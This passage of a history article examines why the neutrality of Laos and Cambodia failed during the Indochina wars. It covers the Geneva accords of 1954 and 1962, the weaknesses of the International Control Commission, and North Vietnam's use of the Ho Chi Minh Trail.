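# Neutral Laos and Cambodia in the Indochina Wars, and Why Neutrality Did Not Protect Them

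## Laos, Cambodia and the meaning of neutrality

Laos and Cambodia, two small kingdoms in mainland Southeast Asia, tried to stay out of the Vietnam War of the 1960s and 1970s. At a conference in 1962, fourteen states agreed by treaty that Laos would be neutral, while Cambodia's neutrality rested only on a declaration by its ruler, Norodom Sihanouk. North Vietnam still moved troops and supplies through both countries, the United States bombed both, and communist movements won civil wars in both in 1975. The Khmer Rouge won in Cambodia, and well over a million people died under their rule before January 1979.

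### The map and the war

Laos is landlocked, with the Mekong River and Thailand along most of its western side and a chain of mountains separating it from Vietnam to the east. Cambodia lies directly to the south, between Thailand and southern Vietnam, with a short coast on the Gulf of Thailand. Vietnam is a long coastal strip, about fifty kilometres wide at its narrowest, and from 1954 a demilitarized zone near the 17th parallel divided it in two. An army moving from north to south had to go through Laos unless it fought its way across that zone or risked the sea.

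North Vietnam began using a route through Laos in 1959. According to Baird's survey of the conflict, *Laos at War*, the route ran from Khammouane province in central Laos south into Cambodia, and the Lao government never gave permission for it. Americans called this network of paths and roads the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

The Lao state was badly placed to stop anyone. France had ruled Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam together as French Indochina. According to *The War in Northern Laos*, a US Air Force history, the French wanted Laos mainly as a buffer to keep Thailand away from their more valuable possessions in Vietnam. In 1902 they ran Laos with seventy-two officials, the smallest colonial staff in their empire. They built three main roads, all impassable in the rainy season. The colonial border between Laos and Vietnam followed a watershed that meant little to the people on either side. Ethnic Lao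 made up 55 percent of the population, and six or seven times as many Lao lived across the Mekong in Thailand.

The Vietnam War grew out of the war that the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement under Ho Chi Minh, fought against the French from 1946. In May 1954 the Viet Minh destroyed the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. A conference at Geneva then divided Vietnam between a communist government in Hanoi and an anti-communist one in Saigon. The participants treated the dividing line as provisional and set national elections for July 1956, according to Vassar College's copy of *The Final Declarations of the Geneva Conference July 21, 1954* (1954). The southern leader, Ngo Dinh Diem, refused to hold them. Hanoi still meant to unite the country under its own rule, and supplied and directed the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. The Soviet Union and China armed the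 North. The United States armed the South, and from 1965 sent large ground forces, because its leaders believed that a communist victory there would spread to neighbouring countries.

In Cambodia one man, Sihanouk, dominated politics until 1970. Laos had three factions, and foreign governments had a hand in all of them:

- The right controlled most of the army of the Royal Lao Government, the internationally recognised government until 1975. Its strong man was General Phoumi Nosavan, and its patrons were Thailand and the United States.
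- The Pathet Lao were the Lao communists. Their public leader was Prince Souphanouvong, and North Vietnam trained and supplied them.
- The neutralists gathered around Prince Souvanna Phouma, who was Souphanouvong's half-brother and several times prime minister, and later around a young officer, Kong Le.

### Neutrality, neutralization and non-alignment

Neutrality in the legal sense is the status of a state that takes no part in a war between other states. It lasts as long as the war does and gives the neutral state duties as well as rights.

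Neutralization is more permanent than ordinary neutrality. An international agreement makes a country neutral in peacetime as well as in war, and outside powers promise to respect its neutrality. Switzerland and Belgium had this status in the nineteenth century. Laos acquired it in 1962, but Cambodia never did.

Non-alignment, by contrast, is a foreign policy, and no treaty defines it. A non-aligned government in the Cold War declined to join either the American or the Soviet bloc but could still take money and weapons from both. Many such governments met at Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955. *Initial Difficulties*, part of the Library of Congress country study of Laos, recounts that the Lao and North Vietnamese prime ministers both spoke there of peace and non-interference. A country can be non-aligned without being neutral, as when it is at war with its neighbour, and a member of an alliance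 can be neutral in a war that its allies are not fighting. Sihanouk claimed both non-alignment and legal neutrality for Cambodia, which made it easy for his critics to treat a complaint about his diplomacy as a complaint about his neutrality.

The legal rules of neutrality are older than the Cold War. Governments wrote them down in 1907 in the Fifth Hague Convention, which deals with war on land. The articles below follow the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) text of *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*.

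- Neutral territory is inviolable (Article 1).
- Belligerents, the states at war, may not move troops or convoys of munitions or supplies across it (Article 2).
- Nobody may form combat units or open recruiting offices there to help a belligerent (Article 4).
- The neutral state "must not allow" any of these acts on its territory (Article 5).
- A neutral that resists a violation, even by force, does not commit a hostile act (Article 10).
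- If it receives belligerent troops on its soil, it must intern them, where possible at a distance from the fighting (Article 11).

A neutral state need not stop private merchants from selling arms to a belligerent (Article 7), but any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides (Article 9). Under the convention, nationals of a state outside the war are neutral persons, but they lose that protection if they commit hostile acts or enlist with one side (Articles 16 and 17).

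Article 5 is the hard one for a weak state to meet, because it has no exception for a government that wants to keep a foreign army out but cannot. Read strictly, it required the Lao government to stop the traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail and intern the North Vietnamese soldiers it caught there. The government would have had to do this with an army whose entire salary bill the United States was already paying in 1958. No article covers what the other belligerent may do when a neutral fails in this duty, and the later argument over American attacks on Cambodia was about this omission.

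Under Article 20, the convention applies only between states that have joined it, and only if every belligerent has joined. But Refworld's commentary on the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) describes the text as largely a statement of existing law, and lawyers generally treat its main rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined.

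### What the 1954 settlement gave each kingdom

The Geneva conference produced a separate ceasefire for each of the three countries and a Final Declaration covering all of them. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Laos* (1954), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, set the terms for Laos. A French general signed it for one side and North Vietnam's vice-minister of defence signed for the other, on behalf of both his own army and the Pathet Lao, but nobody signed for the royal government.

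French and Vietnamese forces were to leave within 120 days. After the ceasefire, no new foreign troops could enter and nobody could build new military bases. France, however, could keep up to 1,500 instructors for the Lao army and up to 3,500 men at two existing bases. Arms could enter only in the quantities needed to defend Laos, and only through seven named places.

Article 14 did the most lasting damage. "Pending a political settlement", Pathet Lao fighters were to gather in two northern provinces, Phongsaly and Sam Neua (now Houaphanh), both on the North Vietnamese border. The article left open who would govern the people there and what would happen if no settlement came. The Pathet Lao soon claimed the whole of both provinces and the exclusive right to administer them. Baird considers this a clear political gain for the movement, which now had a base that other governments recognised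 and a chance to learn how to govern.

An International Control Commission of Indian, Canadian and Polish members was to supervise all this, with inspection teams at seven fixed points and mobile teams along the frontiers. It could adopt most recommendations by majority, but its decision had to be unanimous if foreign troops refused to leave or violated the country's integrity. Because Poland was a communist state and Canada a Western ally, the commission was least likely to agree in these cases, which mattered most. If the members could not agree, they could only send majority and minority reports to the governments that had met at Geneva.

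Cambodia came out of the conference in a stronger position than Laos. *Geneva Accords, Laos (1954)*, a dictionary entry from the Université du Québec à Montréal, explains that Vietnamese and Chinese pressure had won the regrouping zones in Laos. Cambodia had no equivalent. The Cambodian guerrillas who had fought beside the Viet Minh disbanded, so Sihanouk did not begin with a rival army holding part of his country.

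In the Final Declaration, which no delegation signed, the conference noted three promises by both kingdoms. They would not ask for foreign military aid beyond what they needed to defend themselves, and the ceasefire terms further limited what Laos could request. They would not enter an alliance that conflicted with the United Nations Charter or, for Laos, with the principles of its ceasefire. They would not agree to host foreign bases unless their security was threatened. In return, each member of the conference promised to respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam and not to interfere in their internal affairs.

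Neither the 1954 ceasefire agreement for Laos nor the Final Declaration uses the word "neutral", although Baird writes, as historians often do, that the accords recognised Laos as a neutral state. The accords' limits on troops, bases and alliances come close to neutrality, but the exceptions are wide. A government that felt threatened could invite a foreign power to set up a base without breaking its promise.

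### Laos from the ceasefire to the next ceasefire

Both sides were working around the settlement within eighteen months. The Pathet Lao and their North Vietnamese backers used the truce for a large recruiting drive and offered schooling or military training in North Vietnam. The Americans thought the French training mission inadequate, and in December 1955 they opened their own military mission in Vientiane, the administrative capital, under the name Programs Evaluation Office. According to the Library of Congress, the Defense Department had taken the mission's officers off the list of active personnel because the State Department feared the mission might look like a violation of the Geneva agreement.

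Souvanna Phouma, prime minister from March 1956, tried to end the division by bringing the communists into the government. Under an agreement of October 1957, the Pathet Lao handed back the two provinces, two of its leaders became ministers, and the royal army was to absorb 1,500 Pathet Lao soldiers while the rest went home (Library of Congress, *Souvanna Phouma*). The National Assembly approved the coalition unanimously. American officials were uneasy about communists entering the government before they had faced voters, and Souvanna visited Washington in January 1958 but left without their full support.

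That May, Laos held elections for 21 additional seats in the Assembly. The Pathet Lao's legal party, the Lao Patriotic Front, and a small ally won 13 of them with barely a third of the votes. According to the Library of Congress's *The 1958 Elections*, this happened because the two main conservative parties could not agree on a common list and split their vote among dozens of candidates. Baird reports allegations that right-wing politicians with CIA backing rigged some of the contests. He gives the official count in the southern province of Attapeu as 20,692 votes for the right-wing candidate and 1,968 for the communist leader Kaysone Phomvihane. According to communist histories, boxes of Kaysone's votes ended up in the river. Baird finds this plausible, but does not believe the further claim that Kaysone won every vote. Both accounts can be true, since the left could have gained from the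 split conservative vote in most places and still lost Attapeu to fraud.

After the result, American officials looked for an alternative to Souvanna's strategy and put their hopes in the army and a new anti-communist group of younger politicians. Souvanna failed to form another government. In May 1959, one of the two Pathet Lao battalions refused to join the royal army after a quarrel over how many of its officers would keep their posts. The government jailed the Patriotic Front's leaders, who later escaped to Houaphanh, and the guerrilla war resumed. Phoumi's candidates won the election of April 1960, which *Time*, in *Laos*, described as rigged.

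On 9 August 1960 Kong Le, a 26-year-old paratroop captain, seized Vientiane almost without bloodshed while the cabinet was away visiting the king. He wanted to end the fighting and corruption and adopt a policy of peace and neutrality, and he asked for Souvanna Phouma as prime minister. The Assembly and the king agreed. Within days Phoumi was in Bangkok asking Thai and American officials for aircraft, fuel and pay for his troops. The Library of Congress reports that Washington immediately and secretly approved the request.

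For the rest of the year the United States recognised Souvanna's government as legal while paying General Phoumi, who was preparing to overthrow it. American officials justified the aid by saying that Phoumi was fighting the Pathet Lao. The Library of Congress found no record of an offensive by his forces against them in those months; the only royal troops who attacked the Pathet Lao were loyal to Souvanna. The Americans still had some reason to worry about the communists. In late September the garrison of Sam Neua panicked and abandoned the town to Pathet Lao forces accompanied by North Vietnamese advisers.

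Thailand, a Western ally, meanwhile blockaded Vientiane, and the city ran short of fuel. Souvanna, the neutral prime minister, responded by accepting a Soviet offer of aid. This made Phoumi's plan to "drive out the communists" look more respectable, and Souvanna's opponents could now cite the aid as evidence that he had never been neutral.

Phoumi attacked Vientiane on 13 December and took it on the 16th. According to the Library of Congress's *The Battle of Vientiane*, his bombardment killed 400 to 500 civilians, most of them Vietnamese residents, while Kong Le lost seventeen men. Soviet aircraft had begun bringing in supplies two days before the attack, and they parachuted food, weapons and radios to Kong Le's column as it withdrew north. On 1 January 1961 his troops, now coordinating their operations with the Pathet Lao, took the Plain of Jars, a plateau in the north-east. Laos had two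 governments. According to the University of Maryland's *Laos Crisis, 1960-1963*, the United States and Thailand recognised the one Phoumi had installed under Prince Boun Oum, and the Soviet Union and China backed Souvanna's.

By March the communist side, supported by the Soviet airlift, threatened both Vientiane and the royal capital, Luang Prabang. As Air & Space Forces Magazine describes, President Kennedy went on television on 23 March with three maps of the lost territory and warned that a communist Laos would endanger all of Southeast Asia. The parties then agreed to a ceasefire, which Baird dates to 24 April 1961 and Infoplease's *Laos* to May, by which time the Pathet Lao and the neutralists held about half the country. In early June North Vietnamese and Pathet Lao forces broke the ceasefire by overrunning a base of the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA was arming against them.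 The fourteen governments had already gathered in Geneva to negotiate a neutral Laos.

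## The 1962 agreement on Laos and how it was supervised

The Geneva conference opened in mid-May 1961 and lasted fourteen months. The participants were Laos, its neighbours (Burma, Cambodia, China, Thailand and the two Vietnams), the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, and India, Canada and Poland, which would supply the inspectors. Britain and the Soviet Union co-chaired the conference. W. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow whom Kennedy used as a roving envoy, led the American delegation, and Georgi Pushkin, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation.

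### Why Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a neutral Laos

Kennedy did not at first support neutrality for Laos. Eisenhower had warned him on leaving office that he must be ready to intervene there. In early March 1961 General Phoumi, the leader of the right, attacked the Pathet Lao with American encouragement and lost badly. Wehrle's study of Kennedy's diplomacy in Laos, *'A Good, Bad Deal'* (1998), traces the president's change of mind to this defeat and to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a few weeks later. In April Kennedy told Richard Nixon that he did not see how he could act in Laos, 5,000 miles away, if he would not act in Cuba, 90 miles away.

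A negotiated settlement also had advantages. A ceasefire would give the United States more time, and talks might draw Souvanna Phouma's neutralists away from the Pathet Lao. If the communists then broke the ceasefire, other governments would be more likely to support American intervention. Kennedy wanted to concentrate on Berlin, which mattered more to him. He faced criticism at home whatever he did in Laos. According to Wehrle, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told his cabinet that Kennedy would be called "an appeaser" if Laos fell and a "warmonger" if he fought for it.

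Geography would have made an American war in Laos hard to supply in any case. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, explained why in a memorandum of September 1961, printed in the State Department's *September-November 1961*, a collection of declassified papers. He estimated that in the dry season the United States could support three divisions in the Mekong valley, in addition to the forces already in SEATO's plans. Two would have to leave when the rains came. Outside the valley, porters, primitive transport and a few helicopters would have to carry everything. Taylor concluded that a war in Laos could not grow to the size of the Korean War. But the same supply limits meant that American troops could do little in the mountains, where the communists were strongest.

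Khrushchev's reasons are harder to establish, since he had just paid for a large airlift to the Pathet Lao and the neutralists. When he met Kennedy in Vienna on 3 June 1961, he dismissed the subject of Laos and reminded Kennedy that the United States had helped overthrow Souvanna. The next morning he was friendlier and agreed to work for a neutral Laos, which was the only thing the two men agreed on in Vienna.

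Chester Bowles, the American under-secretary of state, suspected that Khrushchev was worried about China and preferred a group of neutral states in Southeast Asia to a Chinese sphere of influence. Wehrle finds this convincing in hindsight, though he says it was far from clear at the time. British officials thought Khrushchev wanted to avoid a partition that would put American troops in southern Laos. In a September 1962 estimate, *Short-Run Outlook for the Laotian Coalition Government* (The Black Vault, 1962), American intelligence agencies thought the communist governments wanted to avoid a large war with the United States but still expected to win Laos by "political-military nibbling".

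These explanations are compatible, but the last is the most relevant to the treaty, because a government that expects to win slowly has good reason both to sign a neutrality agreement and to keep the inspectors weak.

American officials did not expect the contest for Laos to end. In September 1961 the ambassadors to Thailand, South Vietnam and Laos predicted in a joint telegram, held in the State Department papers, that the communists would accept a government under Souvanna and then try to replace it through subversion and elections. They thought the non-communists had a chance of winning those elections. The Thai and South Vietnamese governments disagreed with the whole approach and preferred to leave Laos divided, with Phoumi holding the Mekong valley.

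### What Laos and the other thirteen governments promised

The agreement of 23 July 1962 consists of a Declaration on the Neutrality of Laos, which contains the political promises, and a Protocol of twenty articles, which deals with troop withdrawals and inspection.

In a statement dated 9 July, which forms part of the Declaration, Laos promised not to join any military alliance or make any other agreement inconsistent with its neutrality. It would not allow foreign bases or let any country use its territory for military purposes or to interfere in another country's affairs. It would require all foreign troops to leave and admit no new ones. The statement dropped the 1954 exception for a government that felt threatened.

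Laos also promised not to recognise the protection of any alliance, "including SEATO". Laos had never been a member of SEATO, but a protocol to the alliance's founding treaty extended its protection to Laos, and the communist delegations insisted that this protection end. Souvanna accepted this. He told Harriman in September 1961 that if North Vietnam attacked, Laos would ask friendly countries for help as a member of the United Nations.

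The other thirteen governments promised to respect Laos's neutrality and, in particular:

- not to threaten or use force against Laos, or interfere in its internal affairs;
- not to attach political conditions to aid;
- not to draw Laos into an alliance, and to respect its wish to do without SEATO's protection;
- not to bring in troops or military personnel "in any form whatsoever", or help anyone else to do so;
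- not to set up bases or other military installations;
- not to use Lao territory to interfere in the affairs of other countries.

These are all promises not to do something. None of the thirteen promised to defend Laos if another broke its promises, so Laos gave up SEATO's protection without receiving another guarantee.

The promises covered the Ho Chi Minh Trail, though less directly than the Americans wanted. In September 1961 Harriman pressed Pushkin for a clause expressly forbidding foreign troops to cross Laos. According to the State Department papers, Pushkin told him, "You want to have everything in your pocket this afternoon." The final text achieved the same result through several clauses, under which Laos could not let anyone use its territory for military purposes and no signatory could introduce troops. The ban on troops applied even though Hanoi, which considered Vietnam a single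 country, could argue that supplying the Viet Cong was not interference in "other countries".

The Protocol set a timetable for enforcing the ban on foreign troops. The Lao government had thirty days to choose the points where the troops would leave the country. The Control Commission then had fifteen days to get its inspectors there, and the troops had another thirty days to leave, which set the deadline at 7 October 1962. The Protocol's broad definition of foreign military personnel included advisers, instructors and technicians, and even foreign civilians who handled the supply of war materials. France could leave some instructors behind if the Lao government wanted them, and Laos could import whatever conventional arms its government considered necessary for defence.

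The Protocol did not deal with the three Lao armies. At a private meeting on 2 July, Harriman told Pushkin that the agreement depended on withdrawing foreign troops and on merging and reducing the royal, neutralist and Pathet Lao forces. Pushkin replied that the merger and reduction were purely an internal Lao matter, like elections, which no one would expect foreigners to supervise (Harriman, 1962, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Conference on Laos to the Department of State*). His view prevailed, so when the agreement came into force each faction still had its own army and territory. The Pathet Lao held most of the border with North Vietnam.

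### How the inspectors' powers took shape

American diplomats foresaw the inspection problem ten months before they signed the agreement. In a September 1961 telegram in the State Department papers, Secretary of State Dean Rusk pointed out that anyone could check whether the Americans had left, but North Vietnamese soldiers would be hard to identify and locate. He wrote that the United States must avoid a "trap" in which it withdrew and left the North Vietnamese largely free to do as they liked. He saw no satisfactory way to verify a withdrawal except a Control Commission with adequate powers. He also thought it unlikely that any Lao government could keep the North Vietnamese from using Laos to bypass the 17th parallel.

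The three ambassadors were more specific about the Lao government's weakness in their joint telegram. They noted that international law would require a neutral Laos to refuse passage to foreign soldiers, and they believed a truly neutral government would want to do so. But it would have between ten and twenty thousand men to police the entire country and would spend its first months trying to establish itself. The ambassadors doubted it could close the Trail even with the Commission's help. Winthrop Brown, the ambassador to Laos, was a little less pessimistic than the other two. He also pointed out that Phoumi, whom they preferred, was already doing little to stop the infiltration.

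The Western delegations wanted an International Control Commission that could decide by majority and keep permanent teams on the routes into South Vietnam. The Soviet delegation wanted its decisions to be unanimous. The Soviet ambassador in Belgrade told his American colleague that Moscow disliked the precedent of putting a neutral country's borders under international control. Georgi Pushkin, the Soviet negotiator, wanted the Commission, after an initial period, to have as little to do in Laos as it had in Cambodia.

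They also argued over whether the Lao government should have to approve each investigation. Pushkin first insisted that it should, but on 29 September he accepted a looser formula, explaining that the inspectors would not necessarily need permission every time if they stayed within a general understanding with the government. The final text uses the word "concurrence" but leaves unclear whether the government has to give it once or for every case.

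The West secured majority voting on opening and conducting investigations, but the Soviet side got a requirement that the conclusions be unanimous. All recommendations also had to be unanimous. Permanent inspection teams were dropped from the text, and inspectors would stay at the exit points only while foreign troops were withdrawing. The new Commission was weaker than the one of 1954 in both its voting rules and its inspection arrangements.

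### Where a complaint about the Trail would stop

In a hypothetical case from early 1963, a villager sees a company of North Vietnamese soldiers marching south near Tchepone, a town in southern Laos that the communists have held since 1961. His report reaches the Canadian member of the Commission in Vientiane, who asks for an investigation.

Under Article 11, the Commission investigates, with the concurrence of the Lao government, when there are reasonable grounds to believe that foreign troops have entered Laos. The three Lao princes had agreed that every government decision needed the approval of all three factions. If concurrence means consent to each investigation, the Pathet Lao ministers could block any inquiry into North Vietnam, which was supplying their movement.

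Pushkin's looser reading allows the complaint to go to a Commission vote. Article 15 requires only a majority to open an investigation, so Canada and India can outvote Poland. But if India wants to avoid a quarrel with Hanoi and does not vote with Canada, no investigation opens.

If India agreed, the inspectors would have to travel to Tchepone through territory that the Pathet Lao controlled. The Protocol required the Lao government to help them and ensure their safety, but the government had no authority in the area. The soldiers would probably leave before the inspectors arrived. In the same September conversation, Pushkin had admitted to Harriman that the North Vietnamese meant to disappear before the Commission could investigate and before anyone had to acknowledge their presence. He added that he assumed the Thais and South Vietnamese would do the same.

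If an inspection team found a camp with North Vietnamese soldiers in it, Article 15 allowed its report to record disagreements among the members but required the conclusions to be unanimous. Article 14 also required unanimity for any decision that someone had violated the ban on foreign troops. Poland could therefore block a finding by not voting for it. The inspectors could still describe the camp, but the Commission could not conclude that it was illegal.

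Article 8 of the Protocol requires the Commission to report violations at once to the two co-chairmen, the British and Soviet governments. Unless the Commission decides unanimously, there is officially no violation to report, although its divided report can still reach London and Moscow. The co-chairmen pass the report on to the other governments and consult them "when appropriate". They are generally responsible for supervising the agreement, but the Protocol gives them no power to order anyone out of Laos and no procedure to follow when they disagree.

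A unanimous finding of a violation would not have changed much, because the fourth paragraph of the Declaration obliged the signatories only to "consult jointly" with Laos and among themselves about measures that might be necessary, not to adopt any. North Vietnam was a signatory, so it would have taken part in consultations about its own troops.

In practice, few complaints would have got as far as this one. Benson's *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accords* recounts that the Pathet Lao made clear from the beginning that inspectors could enter their territory only with prior approval and under severe restrictions. The 1961 ceasefire had never fixed boundaries between the factions, so inspectors could not easily tell who had advanced. The Polish member blocked permanent teams on the Plain of Jars, where rival garrisons were close together, and at Attopeu in the south. American intelligence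 agencies expected the inspectors' occasional visits to make traffic on the Trail "somewhat more difficult" but not to reduce it seriously.

### What Pushkin promised Harriman

The treaty gave nobody the power to make North Vietnam leave Laos, so a great deal depended on whether the Soviet Union would make it leave. Harriman believed he had a Soviet promise to do this, but accounts differ on what was promised.

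The most detailed contemporary record is a telegram that Harriman sent on 13 September 1961, which the State Department later published. The evening before, Pushkin had given a dinner for the American delegation and then talked privately with Harriman for two and a half hours. In reply to direct questions, Pushkin said that the Soviet Union "could and would control North Viet-Nam" and would continue to support Souvanna if the Pathet Lao attacked him politically or militarily. He proposed that each co-chairman police its own side, with the Soviet Union responsible for the communist states and Britain for the others. He also said that North Vietnam was ready to keep an agreement and that the Soviet Union could guarantee it.

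Harriman asked Pushkin what kind of neutrality he had in mind. Pushkin answered, "Your kind," and gave Finland as an example. He suggested that Laos could be the last country to become communist. Harriman objected that Khrushchev had already promised that place to the United States, so Pushkin moved Laos to next to last.

Wehrle describes the same bargain and includes China in the guarantee, though he places it soon after the Vienna summit in June. He also quotes Harriman, who later wondered what the Soviet Union gained by taking responsibility for its allies when it could have let them break the agreement and denied any involvement.

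Gale's *Records of the US State Department*, a publisher's introduction to a microfilm collection, gives a different version. It says that Harriman and his deputy, William Sullivan, reached an informal understanding with Pushkin during the 1962 sessions. Under this understanding, the Soviet Union would not feel obliged to respond to American activities in Laos on behalf of its ally North Vietnam, as long as the United States did not technically violate the Protocol. In the first version, Moscow instead promises to restrain North Vietnam.

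The diplomatic record supports the first version much better. The telegram of 13 September reports an explicit guarantee, written down within a day, and Harriman acted as if he believed it. In March 1962 he told Phoumi and his deputies in Vientiane that the Soviet Union would see to a North Vietnamese withdrawal. Neither the September telegrams nor Harriman's report of his meeting with Pushkin on 2 July 1962 contains a Soviet promise to overlook American activities. But the official papers are incomplete, and Sullivan often wrote separate notes of meetings for the president alone, so the lack of a document does not rule out the second version. The two versions could both be true if the governments settled for mutual tolerance once they saw that Moscow could not deliver the first promise, though nothing in these telegrams shows that they did.

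The treaty did not include the guarantee. Article 8 has the two co-chairmen supervise the agreement together, and no clause makes the Soviet Union responsible for North Vietnam. Pushkin had also become more cautious within weeks of the dinner. On 29 September he did not deny that some North Vietnamese had gone south, but he blamed the fighting in South Vietnam mainly on a popular uprising against its government.

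Events before the signing also gave reason to doubt that Moscow could keep such a promise. Early in 1962 Phoumi refused to give up the defence ministry, so Harriman decided to force him into the coalition by cutting off American money. He asked Pushkin to keep the Pathet Lao from exploiting the royal army's weakness, and Pushkin agreed. The Americans then suspended a grant of $3 million a month. On 2 May Pathet Lao and North Vietnamese troops attacked the royal garrison at Nam Tha in the north-west, and Phoumi's soldiers fled.

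Many American officials blamed the Soviet government for the attack, but Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, thought that the Pathet Lao and North Vietnamese had probably acted on their own. He reminded Washington how much trouble it had controlling Phoumi, who depended on American money far more than the Pathet Lao depended on the Soviet Union. If Moscow pressed its allies too hard, they could turn to China. Kennedy sent 5,000 troops to Thailand's border with Laos, and the fighting died down by the end of May. On 11 June Souvanna announced a coalition with Phoumi and Souphanouvong as his deputies. The conference could now finish its work, but the attack had already shown that Pushkin's assurance meant little in a crisis.

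Sullivan later recalled that the Americans had begun the talks believing that Moscow dictated policy to both China and North Vietnam, and realised only near the end that it did not. In an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Harriman also accepted that the Soviet side had lacked the influence to change North Vietnam's policy. He called the understanding "this Pushkin agreement" and regretted that Pushkin had died soon afterwards, because nobody else in the Soviet foreign ministry knew the details as well.

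Kennedy complained to Khrushchev about Laos in April 1963, in a message that Harriman delivered in Moscow. The message, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Letters*, opened by recalling "our mutual commitment in Vienna". According to Wehrle, Khrushchev virtually refused to discuss Laos, perhaps because he was embarrassed that he could not control the Pathet Lao.

### The withdrawal deadline of 7 October 1962

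The withdrawal was the first test of the agreement and the easiest for the inspectors to observe, because troops were supposed to leave by known routes and checkpoints at times announced in advance. All 666 American military advisers left this way by the deadline.

North Vietnam had an estimated 10,000 troops in Laos. On 27 August, fifteen of them left through a checkpoint in front of the inspectors. A month later no more had done so, according to the American intelligence estimate of 26 September in The Black Vault. The intelligence agencies thought that a few more technicians and other non-combatants might still leave through a checkpoint. Later histories put the final number who left this way at a few dozen at most. On 9 October, North Vietnam told the Lao foreign ministry that its troops had withdrawn in accordance with the agreement.

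Inspectors saw a few dozen people leave, and an American estimate put the number who had been in Laos at 10,000, but the difference between these figures is not a count of those who stayed. The September estimate reported that some North Vietnamese appeared to have gone home secretly, and predicted that many combat units would move quietly across the border or close to it, from where they could return at short notice. The agencies believed that "substantial numbers" were still in Laos but doubted that the United States could find out by the deadline how many had left.

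This uncertainty was a failure of the agreement. An army that really was going home had every reason to march past the inspectors and be counted. Because North Vietnam withdrew its troops in secret, or not at all, no one could verify its claim of 9 October. Inspectors could confirm the departure of people who passed through the checkpoints, but they had no means of searching the rest of the country for troops who had stayed.

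Benson concludes that only the United States and the Soviet Union complied with the withdrawal terms, which slightly overstates the compliance of both. The Soviet airlift to the Plain of Jars continued until December, and the Soviet Union then gave aircraft to each of the three factions.

Roger Hilsman, a senior State Department official, recalled that Harriman wanted the American record to be "absolutely clean" so that the communists would bear the blame if the settlement failed. But Benson also reports that the United States kept supporting the irregular highland forces it had organised before the agreement. It reduced the aid and limited the units to defensive operations, but Thai police advisers stayed with them. The Protocol required foreign military advisers of any nationality to leave Laos, so the Thai advisers' presence was a violation, even though they were far fewer than the North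 Vietnamese.

Souvanna had told Harriman before the agreement that no one would cross Laos from north to south once the country was neutral. By the autumn of 1962 he was prime minister, but his government could not send officials, let alone soldiers, into the areas where the North Vietnamese were. North Vietnam still needed the route through Laos to supply the war in the South, and Souvanna did not press the North Vietnamese to leave.

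## Why North Vietnam would not give up its route through Laos

Sending large numbers of North Vietnamese soldiers across the demilitarized zone would have been an open invasion. By going through Laos, the soldiers could walk around the western end of the zone and turn east into South Vietnam at many points along its mountain border.

In May 1959 the leadership in Hanoi set up an army unit to run a secret supply route and named it Group 559, after the month and year. The first porters took the direct way across the demilitarized zone, each carrying four rifles or a 44-pound box of ammunition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) dates the first trip to 10 June 1959. In 1960 a plantation owner found a bundle of rifles left behind, and early in 1961 the North Vietnamese began moving the route to the Lao side of the mountains. Baird dates their use of Laos to 1959, so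 some traffic may have gone that way from the start. By either account, the route was in Laos before the fourteen governments signed the 1962 agreement.

The ceasefire during the Geneva talks made the route more secure. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 19*, an official American history page, the Pathet Lao used the pause to seize towns, including Tchepone, which they then let the North Vietnamese turn into a major supply depot. The town was 80 miles from the Mu Gia Pass, one of the main crossings from North Vietnam, and 25 miles from Khe Sanh in South Vietnam.

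### From footpaths to truck roads

For the first few years people moved supplies on their backs or pushed them on bicycles, which could carry 400 pounds when fitted with stronger suspension and wider handlebars. In 1964 the North Vietnamese began rebuilding the Trail for trucks. They used Chinese and Soviet machinery and added underground barracks, workshops and fuel depots. Watchers at the Mu Gia Pass reported 2,294 trucks between December 1964 and May 1965, or about a dozen a day.

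Most of the Vietnamese figures below come from National Defence Journal's *Truong Son Strategic Transportation Line* (2019), an anniversary article by a colonel at the Vietnam Military History Institute. Truong Son is the Vietnamese name for the mountain range.

| Date | Men or supplies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1959 | 440 men in the first battalion | National Defence Journal |
| 1959–1964 | just over 2,500 tons delivered, all to central Vietnam | National Defence Journal |
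| 1963 | about 8,000 soldiers sent south | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 1964 | about 12,000 soldiers sent south, and twice as many the next year | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 1965 | 6,000 porters and 80,000 labourers at work | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Dry season 1967–68 | 63,024 tons delivered | National Defence Journal |
| Dry season 1971–72 | 64,785 tons delivered | National Defence Journal |
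| Two years before the 1975 offensive | 413,450 tons delivered | National Defence Journal |
| 1975 | 90,000 troops on the route | National Defence Journal |

The tonnage figures are precise, but they come from the army that moved the supplies and appear in a celebratory article. People's Army Newspaper, the Vietnamese army's daily, reports that more than two million soldiers went south by the Trail, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a million at most. The large final tonnage is plausible because American air attacks on the Trail had ended by early 1973 and trucks could move more freely.

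When Hanoi signed the 1962 agreement, the Trail was still mostly footpaths and carried few supplies. Closing it might have looked like a modest concession, but Hanoi would also have given up the chance to expand the route, which it was doing quickly by 1964.

North Vietnam also kept soldiers in Laos to protect the Trail. Air & Space Forces Magazine says 6,000 stayed after the withdrawal deadline of October 1962. Benson cites about 5,000 for May 1963, including troops supporting the Pathet Lao. North Vietnam had battalions near the mountain passes in Khammouane province, on both sides of Route 9 near Tchepone, and in Attopeu in the far south. The historian Arthur Dommen, on whom Benson relies, inferred from these positions that their task was to guard the whole border and keep the trails open. These battalions had a separate chain of command from the Vietnamese serving inside Pathet Lao battalions.

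Later the North Vietnamese added fuel pipelines. They began the first in July 1968, according to the CIA's *The North Vietnamese Logistical System*. It ran through the Mu Gia Pass into Laos and could carry roughly 1,000 tons a day.

### Twelve tons a day

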